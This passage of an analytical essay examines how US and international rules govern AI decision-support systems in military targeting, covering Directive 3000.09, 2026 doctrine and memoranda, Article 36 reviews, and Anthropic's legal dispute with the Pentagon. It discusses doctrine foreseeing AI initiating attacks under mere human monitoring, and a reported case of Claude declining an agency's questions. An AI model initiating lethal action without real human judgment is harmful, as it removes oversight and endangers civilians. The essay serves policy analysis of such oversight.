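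Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. One named person would be accountable for each attack that relies on AI to generate targets. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. The reviews could require a large staff. If each took 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets a day at each of four stages would occupy 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

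CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update of the definitions.

Adding decision-support systems to the directive would change less than its critics might hope. If an operator still selected each target, the system would presumably count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior officials' review, but it would still need realistic testing, trained users and a legal review. Its display would also have to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. That requirement could have helped at Centcom, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and Palantir said this was not its job.

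The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles already cover decision-support systems, because they apply to all its uses of AI. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to understand the technology and its data sources well enough for their role. But the principles are a page of general aims, and the detailed procedures in the directive apply only to weapons.

### The American changes of 2026

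Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about a later court ruling, he also directed the Pentagon that month to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. A supplier that accepts this wording cannot forbid a use that the law permits.

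The military revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not release the new version, so the latest public edition is still the one from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

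These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they do not authorise anyone to let AI start attacks today. The same document tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report, includes the official replies. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision had taken several years and drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That could be true of current practice even if the doctrine plans for something else, but it leaves open which decisions are critical. If approving an attack is a critical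 decision but nominating the target is not, the official's statement would still be true of an officer who approves whatever targets appear on the list.

On 25 June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. It said the system would not select or strike targets on its own. But the system will continuously scan intelligence, so it may initiate part of the targeting process by bringing a target to a commander's attention before anyone has asked about it.

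### Whether a revised directive exists

On 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells Hegseth to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties.

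The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its closest term is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person can monitor a system without deciding about each target, so this definition would suit the arrangement foreseen in the April doctrine. Hegseth could still keep the older phrase in his revision, because the memorandum does not direct him to remove it. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

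The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on plans for a new command for drones and robots, does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence either way. The 2023 version therefore seems to be the latest one that outsiders can read, and it is not publicly known whether its replacement will cover decision-support systems.

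### International commitments

Kahn and colleagues point out that two international texts explicitly mention automation bias. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This wording covers more than weapons, so it includes staff who work with decision-support systems.

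A provisional text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This would require more than training, because an army would have to test its officers to detect the bias. However, the talks are about autonomous weapons, so an agreement based on this text might not cover a headquarters where an officer approves every target.

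The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also treats autonomous weapons and decision support differently. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant". These bans would not have covered Lavender as *+972* described it, because an officer approved each attack. For decision support, the ICRC's blog offers only the principle that a system's output must not replace human judgment.

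The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more generally. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, participating states produced a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement but is not legally binding. The United States and China declined to endorse the declaration from the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends? | Main demand |
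|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal US policy | Apparently not | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Internal US policy | Yes | Appropriate judgment and care |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None | Yes | Training against automation bias |
| UN provisional text (May 2025) | None yet | Probably not | Measures to detect and reduce automation bias |
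| ICRC position (2021) | None | No | A treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Seoul blueprint (2024) | None | Yes | Appropriate human involvement |

The texts that cover decision-support systems ask for little that an inspector could check. The more specific demands are mostly about weapons.

### Whether lawyers must review the software first

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I could fill part of this gap. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

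Whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare, and therefore needs legal review, is disputed. Binoculars also help soldiers find targets, but nobody thinks lawyers must review them as weapons. If everything that informs an attack needed a review, maps and spreadsheets would need one too.

But Article 36 also covers methods, or ways of fighting. Scoring almost everyone in a territory and attacking the people with the highest scores in their homes is a method, even if no part of the software is a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want legal reviews of decision-support systems to be mandatory because they consider such systems a "means or method of warfare". This seems right for software that nominates people as targets, and much less so for software that schedules fuel deliveries. A state could reasonably limit mandatory reviews to systems whose output may determine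 whom or what its forces attack.

The review would have to cover how the software is used as well as the software itself. A lawyer could not have determined from Lavender's code alone whether its use was lawful, because that depended on the threshold, on how many human sources had to confirm a suspect and on how long officers spent checking. The Israeli military could halve the number of confirming sources, as it reportedly did, without changing the code. A useful review would therefore approve the software together with a procedure for using it, and the military would need a new review to relax that procedure.

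Directive 3000.09 already has a rule like this for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to Maven, it would have to decide whether replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok was a substantial change. The replacement probably was substantial for any task in which the language model ranked targets or wrote the briefs that commanders read.

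How the Pentagon classifies a system can greatly affect how much legal review it receives. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up delivery of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Officials who reject a request to use the equipment must sign an explanation, which gives them a reason to approve it. The memo does not apply to targeting software in general, but a similar rule would spare most decision-support systems from close legal review.

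### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit military use of AI through its contracts. It had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

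Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon mainly worries that a supplier's restrictions could stop a system from working in the middle of an operation and cost lives. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes two incidents that the government cited: Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Trump's June memorandum reflects the same worry by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

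Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against him under one and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other, a 2018 law on procurement security. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

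Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

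The courts are deciding when the government may exclude a supplier, so neither outcome will settle how much judgment an officer must exercise. Anthropic's two reported prohibitions did not cover recommending targets to a person, and Claude was part of Maven while those prohibitions were in force. A rule that requires only that a human make the final decision would permit an officer to approve a target nomination after 20 seconds.

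There is a good case that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits on military force. A company can change its terms or go out of business, and voters cannot remove its managers. But the Pentagon's case would be more persuasive if the government had set clearer limits. "Any lawful use" depends on a body of law that does not specify how closely a person must examine a machine's recommendations.

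### Three standards and a reviewer with three minutes

The practical differences between "human in the loop", "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" are easiest to see with a single file. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes to assess the phone repairer, whose score is barely above the threshold. The only informant against him is untested and, according to an old report, he refused to join an armed group.

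A reviewer meets the "human in the loop" standard by pressing a button, whether he takes all three minutes or only three seconds, and even if he approves the attack just because the score is above the threshold. The standard's one real protection is that nobody is attacked unless a reviewer has opened their file.

That protection disappears if AI initiates actions and a person only monitors them. The reviewer then has three minutes to stop the attack on the repairer, which goes ahead if he is busy with another file. Under the arrangement the April doctrine foresees, a backlog of unopened files could lead to a series of attacks that nobody has considered.

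What counts as "appropriate human judgment" depends on the target. Three minutes may be plenty to confirm on live video that a tank is firing, but probably not enough to decide whether the repairer is a fighter. A reviewer who approved the attack anyway could say that his commander thought three minutes appropriate, and nothing in Directive 3000.09 would clearly prove him wrong. Investigators would have more to go on, but only after a mistaken strike had killed the repairer. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it.

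Campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", and Bloomberg says American policy falls far short of it. States have not agreed on a definition. Supporters generally want the person in control to understand what the system does, know enough about the particular attack to judge it, and have the time and authority to refuse. Under this standard, a reviewer who could not resolve the contradiction in the repairer's file within three minutes would have to send it back, and his superiors would have to accept one fewer attack.

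| Standard | What the reviewer must do | May he approve on the score alone? | What happens if nobody opens the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve or reject | Yes | No attack |
| AI initiates, human monitors | Intervene if something seems wrong | The attack needs no approval | The attack goes ahead |
| Appropriate human judgment | Whatever his superiors consider appropriate | Unclear | No attack, if an operator must select each target |
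| Meaningful human control | Understand the case or send it back | No | No attack |

The word "control" describes what autonomous weapons lack better than it describes the problem with decision support. The reviewer has complete control over the attack on the repairer, since it cannot happen without him, but he may not have formed his own judgment about whether the man is a fighter. The American phrase, which refers to judgment, therefore suits decision-support systems, although "appropriate" makes it hard to enforce and the directive does not apply to these systems.

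An army could make the standard easier to enforce by specifying which questions a reviewer must answer rather than how long he must take. Before approving an attack on a person, he might have to record what evidence exists apart from the score, how old it is, and what in the file counts against it. If he could not, the system would not accept his approval. Three minutes might be enough to review the file of a man shown firing rockets in two recent videos. The repairer's file would go back to the analysts, because one untested informant's claim does not explain why a man who refused to join an armed group should now count as one of its fighters.
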